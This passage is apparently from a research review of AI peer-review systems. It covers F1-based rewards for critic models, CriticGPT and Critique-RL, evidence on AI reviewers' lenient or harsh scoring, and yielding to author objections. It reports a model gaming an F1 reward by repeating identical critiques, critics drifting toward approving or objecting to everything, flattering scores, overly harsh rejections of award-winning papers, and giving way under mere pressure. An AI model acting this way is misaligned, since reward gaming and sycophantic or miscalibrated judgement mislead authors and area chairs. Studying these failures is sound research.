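Human reviewers wrote 81.1% of the points labelled unsound, while language models wrote 72.8% of the points labelled both sound and substantive. These shares depend on how many points each group contributed, and criticism by other language models may be easier for the labelling model to follow. Human reviewers may also rely on knowledge that isn't in the paper. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that agreement with human reviewers is a good measure of whether criticism is correct.

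### Rewarding precision and recall together

Ryu and colleagues reward a whole review for its F1 score:

$$P = \frac{\text{sound and substantive points in the review}}{\text{all points in the review}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{known good points that the review covers}}{\text{all known good points}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The known good points are the sound and substantive ones in the dataset for that paper. During training, a reward model with four billion parameters judges soundness, and a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judges whether a point is substantive and whether it covers a known one. A match must make the same criticism at least as specifically, so "The comparison seems unfair" wouldn't match the complaint about the extra training data.

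Suppose a paper has six known flaws, and every good point in a review matches a different one.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe point, which is right | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Twelve points, five of them good | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Thirty points, including all six flaws | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The first review would score highest on precision alone, and the third on recall alone. The second scores highest on F1, even though seven of its twelve points are bad.

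In this example, F1 equals $2k/(n+6)$ for a review with $n$ points, $k$ of them good. Adding a point raises the expected score whenever its chance of identifying a known flaw the review hasn't already covered is above $k/(n+6)$, or half the current F1. For the second review, this threshold is 28%. Training on F1 therefore rewards some guesses that are more likely wrong than right. This is fine for a list that an expert will check, but less so for a review that goes straight to an area chair.

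A model can also game an F1 reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model's critiques for resembling human ones. The model wrote far too many critiques when rewarded for recall, and eventually repeated identical ones when rewarded for F1. In the example above, replacing the seven bad points with copies of the good ones would raise F1 from 0.56 to 0.91 if the copies counted. To prevent this, the researchers told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

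The same idea is appearing outside peer review. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) starts with rewards for covering a list of desired content, which don't screen out low-quality material. It adds a measure of how much of each response is both necessary and factually correct, and rewards a weighted F1 score.

### One small model, several rewards

The comparison with other training methods is unusually well controlled. Ryu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same round of SFT on good review points before applying each of the other methods, then tested the resulting models on 100 papers. All figures are percentages.

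| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| SFT | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| SFT, then DPO, a preference reward or a similarity reward | 20.6–24.9 | 26.5–35.2 | 17.1–23.7 |
| SFT, then the F1 reward (PaperCritic) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |

(The researchers calculated F1 for each paper and then averaged it, so it doesn't follow directly from the other two columns.)

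None of the conventional methods got precision above 25%. For the preference reward, which resembles the judge's half of the reward in ReviewRL, a judge model compared each review with a set of human-written points. The judge was already instructed to choose the sounder and more substantive of the two and to penalise false premises, but that wasn't enough. The F1 reward's separate check of every point probably matters. The preference reward may also have fallen short because the human points weren't filtered for quality, so a mediocre review could often win.

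Some of PaperCritic's advantage may come from the set-up. Its soundness reward model was trained on judgements by GPT-5.4, which also graded the final test. PaperCritic's reviews were also more than twice as long as those of the other trained models (about 1,240 tokens, or word fragments, against roughly 500), and longer points may be easier to match. The matcher is instructed to ignore length but may not always do so.

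Much larger models didn't beat PaperCritic. Claude Opus 5, with only a prompt, found 73.8% of the known good points, but its precision was 29.3% and its F1 was 39.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an F1 of 39.3. PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.75 to 12.62 points, and its lead over Opus is barely significant. But with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, PaperCritic again led both, by about 11 points.

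When asked for a list of serious criticisms, these chatbots produce many, and most are wrong or unimportant. This low precision is surprising in models that flatter authors, but a chatbot that gives generous scores may still make careless criticisms.

PaperCritic's training also carried over to papers in other sciences. On 50 papers from Nature and its sister journals, F1 rose from 22.7 for the original model to 26.8 after SFT and 58.7 after reinforcement learning. A version with eight billion parameters did worse than the smaller one on the ICLR papers, with an F1 of 34.9. Ryu and colleagues suspect this was due to the choice of base model and insufficient tuning. They report single training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

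### Silence and invented faults

The researchers also removed parts of the reward one at a time and trained the model again.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No reward for coverage | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No check for soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No check for substantiveness | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Precision counts only matched points | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

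Without the reward for coverage, nearly two-thirds of the model's points were good, but it missed about 90% of the known flaws. A model that made one safe criticism, or repeated it in different words, would produce this pattern. Such a review looks kind to an author because it criticises the paper less than a good reviewer would, even though no one rewarded the model for pleasing anyone.

Removing the soundness check has the opposite effect. The model finds slightly more of the known flaws than PaperCritic does, but its precision falls almost to the level of the untrained model, so the real flaws are mixed in with many invented ones. These reviews would look tough to anyone who counted criticisms, but they would waste a lot of authors' time, and an area chair who learned to distrust them might overlook the real flaws.

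Giving criticism more weight in REMOR's reward carries the same risk. A model made harsher this way might give the right scores on average for the wrong reasons.

Removing the check that points are substantive did the least harm, perhaps because the known points are all substantive and the reward for coverage already steers the model towards them. The last row shows why a correct point should count even if nobody has made it before. When only matched points counted towards precision, measured precision fell by more than half. GoodPoint's measure of precision has the same weakness.

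Ryu and colleagues also tried rewarding each point as the model wrote it. The reward was −1 for an unsound point, +1 for a newly covered flaw, and as low as −0.5 for stopping while known flaws remained. Despite the penalty for stopping early, this version reached an F1 of only 37.1.

Developers can also set the balance deliberately. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) trained a critic to judge solutions to maths problems. The critic earned 0.8 for recognising a wrong solution and 0.6 for recognising a right one. With these rewards, the best strategy is to call a solution wrong whenever the chance of an error is above $0.6/1.4$, or 43%. Swapping the two rewards raises the threshold to 57%. As expected, the critic trained with the swapped rewards approved more solutions, and a smaller share of those it approved were right, even though its training included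 no preference for praise.

### Questions instead of accusations

PaperCritic's phrasing became odd in places during reinforcement learning. "Can you" appeared in none of the SFT model's review points but in 71.9% of PaperCritic's, and "but it is unclear that" rose from 0.3% to 41.9%. Points with "can you" were sound more often than the others, by 15.5 percentage points, and also matched known criticisms more often.

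One likely reason is that a question asserts less. "Can you show that the gain doesn't come from the extra data?" is harder to get wrong than "the gain comes from the extra data". The model may therefore have learned to hedge to avoid being wrong, whereas GoodPoint's training might teach hedging because authors find it kinder. In both cases, an area chair could read a question about a fatal flaw as a polite request. The higher match rate suggests that the questions usually reflect real concerns. Ryu and colleagues leave the causes of the habit to future work.

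Complaints about inconsistent notation also rose from 0.3% to 9.5% of points, although they were much less likely to be sound. In one case, PaperCritic objected to an equation and proposed a correction identical to the original.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI had encountered the same trade-off in computer code two years earlier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Paid contractors inserted a subtle bug into the code and described it. They then ranked several critiques of the edited code, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.

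This is mostly ordinary preference training, except that the raters knew at least one thing a good critique should contain. When the researchers trained critics only on comparisons of unedited code, the critics did far worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that lower agreement among the raters produced a worse reward model. So preferences can indicate correctness fairly well when the rater already knows part of the answer. For review models, the equivalent would be to plant an error in a paper before asking experts which of two reviews is better.

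CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But critics that invented more problems also tended to catch more of the real ones. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT made fewer and more accurate claims. On naturally occurring bugs, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, which had received more training. It was more accurate and more thorough than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, so training can improve both together.

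To choose a point on this trade-off without retraining, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages that the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets the bonus for each additional comment. A larger $\lambda$ gives a more thorough critique with more false alarms. A review system could use the same method to write a short list for authors and a longer one for a reviewer who has time to check it.

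Human editing also helped. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and their final critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented problems or nitpicks.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. A human rater's approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer has no serious flaws.

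OpenAI later built an automatic reviewer for code written by AI agents. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one of several safeguards against serious bugs. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI favoured precision over recall to keep developers' trust, and developers inside the company changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. Favouring precision is reasonable for a tool that people can switch off. But a count of accepted comments, like GoodPoint's measure of success, doesn't account for bugs that the reviewer didn't mention.

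### Helping is different from judging

In code and mathematics, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so researchers can train critics without human ratings. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses feedback from running the code. The obvious choice is to reward the critic for being helpful. One model answers a question, the critic comments, and the first model revises its answer. The critic earns a reward if the revision is correct.

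Rewarding a critic based on another model's revised answer turns out to be a poor way to teach it to judge whether the original answer was right. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried several versions of this reward on school maths problems. When the critic received 1 for any correct final answer, it became too conservative and encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone. When it received 1 for a repaired wrong answer and only 0.2 for a correct answer that was kept, it became too aggressive and led the other model to change correct answers.

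An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first model answers 80% of questions correctly. If the critic approves everything, accuracy stays at 80%. If the critic objects to everything, 40% of the wrong answers get fixed but 30% of the right ones become wrong, so accuracy falls to 64%.

| Critic | Final accuracy | Average reward, 1 for any correct answer | Average reward, 1 for a repair and 0.2 for a kept answer |
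|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Objects to everything | 64% | 0.64 | 0.19 |

One reward favours a critic that approves everything and the other favours one that objects to everything, but neither critic can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

To solve this, Xi and colleagues trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earned reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, it also earned reward for successful revisions, while a KL penalty kept it close to the first-stage model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method improved performance by 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and by 5.70% on others. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) uses the same two stages to train critics of AI-written web pages. It scores judgements of met and unmet requirements separately, so that a critic can't do well by always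 giving the more common verdict.

*ReCrit* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to reconsider its answers to scientific questions. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model corrected 3.89% of its answers but changed 3.72% from right to wrong, for almost no net gain. A reward that distinguished between these two changes, and between answers that stayed right and answers that stayed wrong, nearly doubled the corrections to 7.54% and reduced the new errors to 3.33%.

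Systems trained on authors' revisions, such as RbtAct and ActReview, are similar to a critic rewarded only for helpfulness. Their training signal is weaker than the one in the maths experiments, where a computer checked whether each revision was correct.

### Who decides what is correct?

A research paper can't be run like code to test whether its conclusion holds, so a reward for correctness helps only as far as the model that judges soundness can recognise it. In PaperCritic, that model's scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with GPT-5.4's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was apparently good enough to roughly double precision. But when Ryu and colleagues used the same small model without training it on GPT-5.4's judgements, the correlation was about zero and PaperCritic's F1 fell to 19.7, below the best conventional methods.

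GPT-5.4 can also mislabel criticisms. To compare its labels with human judgement, three PhD students annotated the review points of seven papers, a small sample for a dataset of 989. As with authors' replies, random errors matter less than systematic ones. GPT-5.4 relies mainly on the paper to judge a criticism, so it might wrongly reject one when the authors have misdescribed their own experiment. A model trained on such labels could learn to accept authors' descriptions uncritically, which would be a form of leniency.

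Su et al. and Fang et al. check a review's citations, which is easier than checking whether its criticism is correct. But a reviewer can cite a real passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Planted errors provide a more reliable test. In *Beyond Imitation*, Clanuwat (2026) argues that AI reviewers should be judged by whether they detect errors instead of how well they imitate people, and tests them by inserting logical contradictions into conference papers. But planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than natural bugs that people had already caught.

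A correct criticism also has to convince somebody. In one experiment from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for judging correctly whether an answer was right. It improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing a judge model of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. Training a reviewer to persuade an area chair could have the same problem, even if every criticism were reliably labeled as correct or incorrect.

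There is little direct evidence that people prefer PaperCritic's reviews. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If both models were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur 23% of the time. When the experts picked the best five points from each pair of reviews, 19 of the 35 points came from PaperCritic.

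PaperCritic writes only criticism, with no score, praise or recommendation to accept or reject, and it doesn't comment on novelty or make points that rely on other papers. Its reward therefore doesn't encourage flattering praise, but the experiments can't show whether it would score papers fairly. A conference that wanted a score would have to get it from a person or another model, and that score could be too generous even if every criticism in the review were correct.

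## Do today's AI reviewers score papers too generously?

Many general-purpose models score papers higher than human reviewers do, but several of the newest don't, and some are now much stricter than people. The gap depends on the model, its version and the prompt. Studies of this question compare AI scores with human ones, so they measure leniency and provide little evidence about sycophancy. Because all the models studied had been through preference training, it is hard to tell how much of their generosity comes from it.

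### Twelve models on the same papers

The widest comparison of AI and human scores on a ten-point scale covers 12 models from five developers. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had the models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, using the same instructions except for each conference's rating scale. For each paper, the researchers subtracted the human reviewers' average score from the model's score, then averaged these differences.

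Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in December 2024, was among the most generous models. It scored papers 1.50 points above the human average for ICLR 2023, 1.81 for ICLR 2025 and 2.43 for NeurIPS 2022. In each of the three sets, it gave at least 93% of the papers an 8 or higher. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored papers 0.45 points below the human average for ICLR 2023 and 0.54 below for ICLR 2025. A smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, scored below the human average on all three sets. Most of the other models scored above the human average, with especially large gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen models.

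The models' age explains only part of this. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the generous Qwen models, came out three days before GPT-5.4. But it is a small model, so ability may matter more than age.

GPT-5.4 may also look stricter than it is because of how Li and colleagues chose the papers. Their ICLR 2025 sample has roughly equal numbers of rejected papers and of each type of accepted paper (posters, spotlights and orals, which are talks). About three-quarters of the sample had therefore been accepted, whereas ICLR rejects most submissions. Most of the papers ICLR accepts are posters, and orals are the smallest group.

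Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 100 rejected papers, 100 posters and 100 orals from ICLR 2026, and compared their scores with human scores separately for each group. GPT-5.4 scored the orals lower than the human reviewers did, but its scores for rejected papers and posters were not statistically significantly different from theirs. If the same was true at ICLR 2025, GPT-5.4 mostly withholds top marks from the best papers and isn't especially tough on weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all three groups higher than the human reviewers did. Its median score for rejected papers was 6, compared with 4 for humans, and it gave 16 of them an 8.

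Some of the higher scores that AI reviewers give may be deserved, because the AI may have read an improved version of the paper. Authors revise their papers after review, and the public copy is often the revised one. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) points out that studies based on accepted papers then compare AI reviews with human reviews of an earlier version.

### High scores despite serious criticism

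Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, avoided this problem by collecting 50 ICLR 2026 submissions before the revised versions appeared. The AI reviewers still scored the papers much higher than humans did. Human reviewers gave them 4.3 on average, GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and both Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL gave them 7.9.

The wording of the reviews was often generous too. Phrases such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of Llama's 50 reviews (94%), although the prompt didn't require a recommendation. They also appeared in 21 of Qwen's 50 reviews (42%), 16 of GPT-5's 50 (32%) and 44 of the 192 human reviews (23%). Some of this praise was no doubt deserved, since 21 of the 50 papers were accepted, but praise that appears in nearly every review does little to help an area chair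 distinguish strong papers from weak ones.

GPT-5 raised serious problems with the papers but still scored them 2.5 points higher than people did. Its reviews raised a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. It also covered 46% of the human concerns that another model had classed as essential, and 12% of the minor ones. An author who reads the whole review may learn a lot from it, but an area chair who mainly looks at the score will get a much more favorable impression of the paper.

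When GPT-5 judged the reviews, it didn't penalise generous scores. It rated its own reviews 6.7 out of 7 on average and the human reviews 3.5. It may favour its own style, and its criteria covered qualities such as understanding and evidence, not whether a review's score was too high.

High scores alone don't prove leniency. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, asked GPT-4o to referee papers from leading finance meetings. The scores averaged 81.9 out of 100 and varied little, with a standard deviation of 2.4. But finance journals keep their referee reports confidential, so there were no human scores for comparison. Selective meetings had also already accepted the papers, so they may have deserved high scores.

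### Weak papers gain the most

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. It gave them an average score of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. For ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5, its scores were 2.48 points higher than the human scores, but for those with a human average of 7.5, they were 0.34 points lower.

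Part of this pattern would appear with any reviewer who keeps to the middle of the scale. A reviewer who gave every paper a 5.7 would add 2.2 points to the weaker group's scores and take 1.8 from the stronger group's. Luck also contributes, because some papers with low human scores had harsh reviewers, and a new reviewer would probably score them higher. GPT-5-mini was more generous to both groups than the reviewer who always gives 5.7, so it seems to have been lenient as well as cautious.

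Zhu and colleagues also report that 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers got an AI score of at least 5.0, the level that at least 95% of accepted posters had reached with human reviewers. That threshold is low, so many of the rejected papers may have reached it with human reviewers too.

GPT-5-mini's scores depended heavily on the prompt. In the main experiment, it received instructions to be critical and an example paper for each possible score, and half of its scores were 8s. Without the example papers, 66% were 8s. With an instruction to be a tough evaluator, only 7% were 8s and 73% were 6s. The averages calculated from these distributions are about 6.8, 7.3 and 5.8 respectively. That one instruction brought the average close to the human average of 5.7, but the model still rarely gave a score below 5.

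Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini on papers from the same two conferences, but with different instructions and a different sample, and only about a fifth of its scores were 8 or higher. It is therefore too simple to call even this one model lenient.

### Human reviewers who use AI

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and counted a review as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. People submitted all of these reviews and could change anything the AI suggested.

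At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored papers written without AI about 0.25 points higher than other reviews did. The gap was nearly the same when the researchers compared only reviews of the same paper. To see which papers benefited, they set aside one random human review of each paper, used its score as a rough measure of quality, and compared the remaining reviews. When the set-aside score was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the others did, but for stronger papers the gap was close to zero. An unlucky low score can't explain this difference, because the set-aside score wasn't part of the comparison.

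The study can't show that AI caused the extra generosity. Reviewers who use AI may be less experienced, more rushed or kinder, and comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't control for these differences. At ICML 2026, average scores were almost identical under the strict AI policy and the looser one. So AI assistance probably has only a small effect on scores, at least when a person still chooses them.

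The difference in scores was much larger when no person was involved. The researchers had GPT-4o write complete reviews of ICLR 2025 papers, without asking it to be lenient or harsh. It scored papers written without AI 1.62 points higher than the human reviewers had, and almost all its average scores lay between 6 and 7, whatever the quality of the papers. People who use AI for reviewing seem to correct much of its generosity, or perhaps they use it mainly to expand on their own criticism.

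### Newer versions of the same models

The table puts the main results in order of the models' release. All the scores are on scales that go up to 10.

| Model | Released | Papers | Difference from the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | ICLR 2025, written without AI | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | ICLR 2025 | +1.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | ICLR 2026 | +3.6 |
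| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | ICLR 2026 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | ICLR 2025 | −0.5 |

The table suggests that leniency declined in OpenAI's models, but the papers and prompts differ from row to row. A better test gives several model versions the same papers and prompt. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) did this in November 2026 with twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

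The papers were 24 submissions to ICLR 2027. Human reviewers had already scored them, but the conference hadn't yet decided which to accept, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. ICLR 2027 uses a scale from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as a vote to accept.

| Reviewer | Share of reviews that favour acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
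| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% each |
| Eight OpenAI models | 0–29% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

In about seven months, Claude Opus went from accepting far more papers than people did to accepting far fewer. The exact shares are rough because they come from only 24 papers, but the drop is not due to chance. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. On 60 other submissions, it fell by 53 points between an earlier and a later version of Gemini.

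The prompt warned the models not to inflate or deflate their scores. Even without the warning, Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 21% of the papers and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 29%, so neither was more generous than the human reviewers.

Some of the new models are probably too harsh. Guo also had them review papers that had won awards at leading conferences, excluding any that a model recognised. GPT-6 Astra gave 18 of 20 a score of 1 or 2, which counts as a vote to reject. Claude Opus 5.5 did the same for 7 of 12. A conference that adopted one of these models to avoid leniency might reject some of its best papers.

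Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also tested Opus 4.6, using a different rating scale, instructions and software, and its scores for rejected papers and posters were close to the human ones. Guo's experiment ran the model in a program called Claude Code. Replacing the program's standard system prompt with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's share from 82% to 57% but didn't change Opus 5.5's ratings at all. Some models' leniency is apparently much easier to shift than others'.

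### Reviews that are too critical

Other research finds that AI reviewers criticise papers too much, or at least criticise them better than people do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields, all from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours deciding whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

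GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers didn't share. One was being overly critical and exaggerating minor issues. This, limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, and losing track of long documents accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms.

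This is good evidence against the idea that AI reviewers only flatter. But the study judged individual criticisms, not scores, and covered only papers that the journals eventually published, so it can't show how generous the models would be to a weak paper. A model can also be too critical of details and too generous overall, as GPT-5's long lists of concerns and high scores for ICLR papers show.

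King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid academic experts. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives researchers feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. In one version, Claude received the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no outside tools. In another, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web.

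GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair, according to Times Higher Education. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, which is 26 of 30 choices if each editor judged all ten. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. The editors' judgments are the most important evidence here, because one AI model may favour another's writing. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style.

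The experiment doesn't fully support King's remark that AI takes the sycophancy out of reviewing. The reviewers didn't have to score the papers or decide whether they were good enough for a journal. Their guidelines asked them to be comprehensive and help the author revise. The AI reviews got higher ratings for their treatment of weaknesses, which is encouraging, but a review can describe weaknesses well and still come with a generous score. The experiment also didn't test whether Claude would have been kinder to an author who hoped for praise.

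### What these results say about the cause

Preference training doesn't always make models lenient, since the models that underrate papers have been through it as well as those that overrate them, but it may still raise their scores. As in the earlier example with biased raters, GPT-5.4 might have been even stricter if its training data had contained no preference for praise. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because developers rarely publish the preference data or the rewards behind their leading models. Comparing the models can't isolate the effect of preference training either, because they also differ in size, pretraining and much else.

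Ignorance of a conference's usual scores, which may explain why the model behind OpenReviewer started out so lenient, doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.6 very well. When Guo told the model that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked it to rate roughly the top 30% as a 3 or a 4, it favoured acceptance for 92% of the papers. With no guidance about scores at all, the figure was 95%. (The model saw one paper at a time, so it couldn't count its acceptances, but a reviewer who took the instruction seriously would have become much stricter.)

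A model's generosity also depends on its task. Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o act as area chair for 230 ICLR 2025 papers. Working from the human reviews, it recommended accepting 19.1% of the papers, while the real area chairs had accepted 46.5%. Yet the same model, with the same preference training, was lenient as a reviewer. It may follow the tone of whatever it reads, since authors write more favourably about their papers than reviewers do. This is a guess, but it would explain both results without flattery.

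Guo tried to find out which part of reviewing had become stricter between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. He removed all scores and recommendations from their reviews and asked both versions to rate the remaining text without seeing the paper. This gives four combinations of writer and scorer. On 79 papers, the share of votes to accept had fallen by 51 points, which splits into three parts:

- Replacing the earlier version's criticism with the later version's lowered the share by 35 points.
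- Replacing the earlier scorer with the later one raised it by 14 points, so Opus 5.5 was actually the kinder judge of the same text.
- The remaining drop of 30 points arose because Opus 4.6's full reviews had been much kinder than its own ratings of the criticism in them. This was less true of Opus 5.5.

Guo also tested the scorers with the paper in view on 22 papers. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 82% of these in its original reviews, 64% when it reread its criticism together with the paper, and 36% when it saw only the criticism. So some of its generosity was in the final score and not in what it had written. Flattery could cause this gap, but so could strengths of the paper that the review didn't fully describe.

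Opus 5.5 also found more weaknesses. Its reviews listed a median of 27, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, after another model rewrote both sets in a neutral style. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those listed by Opus 5.5 and 87% of those listed by Opus 4.6. If this check is reliable, most of the extra criticism was well founded, and Opus 4.6 was lenient partly because it missed problems. Better training for accuracy could have fixed that without reducing the model's tendency to please authors.

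### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a general-purpose model's review scores before and after preference training. Research on specialised review models comes close, but neither Zeng and colleagues nor REMOR's developers reported average scores before and after reinforcement learning. The change in OpenReviewer's scores came from supervised fine-tuning.

The comparison is possible because some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, used such copies to study agreement with users, though he tested 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, rather than paper reviews. He measured how much more often a model endorsed an option when the user claimed to have settled on it. Post-training raised this effect in all four model families he tested. The sharpest rise, from 19 to 42 percentage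 points, came with DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B. A model that agrees more with users might also be kinder to authors, but a user who asks for a critical review hasn't stated a preference for praise.

A test on papers could work like this:

1. Take the published versions of an open model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Starting with SFT avoids the problem that a model fresh from pretraining often can't fill in a review form.
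2. Have each version review the same submissions, in the form that the human reviewers saw and from after the model's training data end.
3. Use several prompts, because a single instruction can move the average score by a point or more.
4. Record the scores and the criticisms separately, and compare both with the human reviews. Set aside one human review of each paper to sort the papers by quality, as in the study of AI-assisted reviews.

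This comparison would need only about 200 papers for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.3 points, if the difference between the two versions' scores for a paper had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

If scores rose after DPO, that stage made the model more lenient, but a preference for praise may not be the reason. To test whether it is, researchers would have to repeat DPO with data altered so that the preferred answer is no more favourable to the user than the rejected one. If scores then stayed lower, the original preferences probably caused the rise. Researchers could also vary who asks for the review, to distinguish sycophancy from general leniency. They could run these tests on open models such as OLMo, but those are much weaker than the latest Claude or GPT models, which only Anthropic and OpenAI could retrain in this way.

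## Do AI reviewers give way when an author objects?

Many AI reviewers give way when an author objects, although the newest models vary widely. In one study, two AI reviewers raised their scores by about half a point on average after objections that contained no new evidence. In a test of thirteen current models on engineering problems, the firmest almost always defended correct work against a mistaken objection, while the weakest gave way half the time.

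Objections are a better test of flattery than first scores. A first score can be too high because the reviewer missed a flaw. When the reviewer has found the flaw and the author disputes it, pleasing the author and judging the paper can require different answers. (Training on authors' replies carries a different risk, that the model learns not to raise such criticism in the first place.)

### Giving way for a reason

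In the earlier example, a reviewer complains that the authors trained their translation model on twice as much data as the baseline. If the authors reply that page six shows equal amounts, and it does, the reviewer should withdraw the complaint. If they only reply that the comparison is fair, the reviewer has no new reason to withdraw it, unless rereading the paper shows that the complaint was mistaken.

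| | Reviewer gives way | Reviewer holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| The objection is right | Withdraws a mistaken criticism | Keeps a mistaken criticism |
| The objection is wrong | Withdraws a sound criticism | Keeps a sound criticism |

How often a reviewer gives way doesn't show whether it can tell right objections from wrong ones. Suppose authors make 100 objections and 60 of them are right. An ideal reviewer gives way to those 60. A reviewer that gives way to 60 objections chosen at random has the same rate, but on average it withdraws 24 sound criticisms and keeps 24 mistaken ones.

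Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore measure two rates:

$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{right answers dropped after mere pressure}}{\text{right answers put under pressure}}, \qquad R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{wrong answers met with evidence}}.$$

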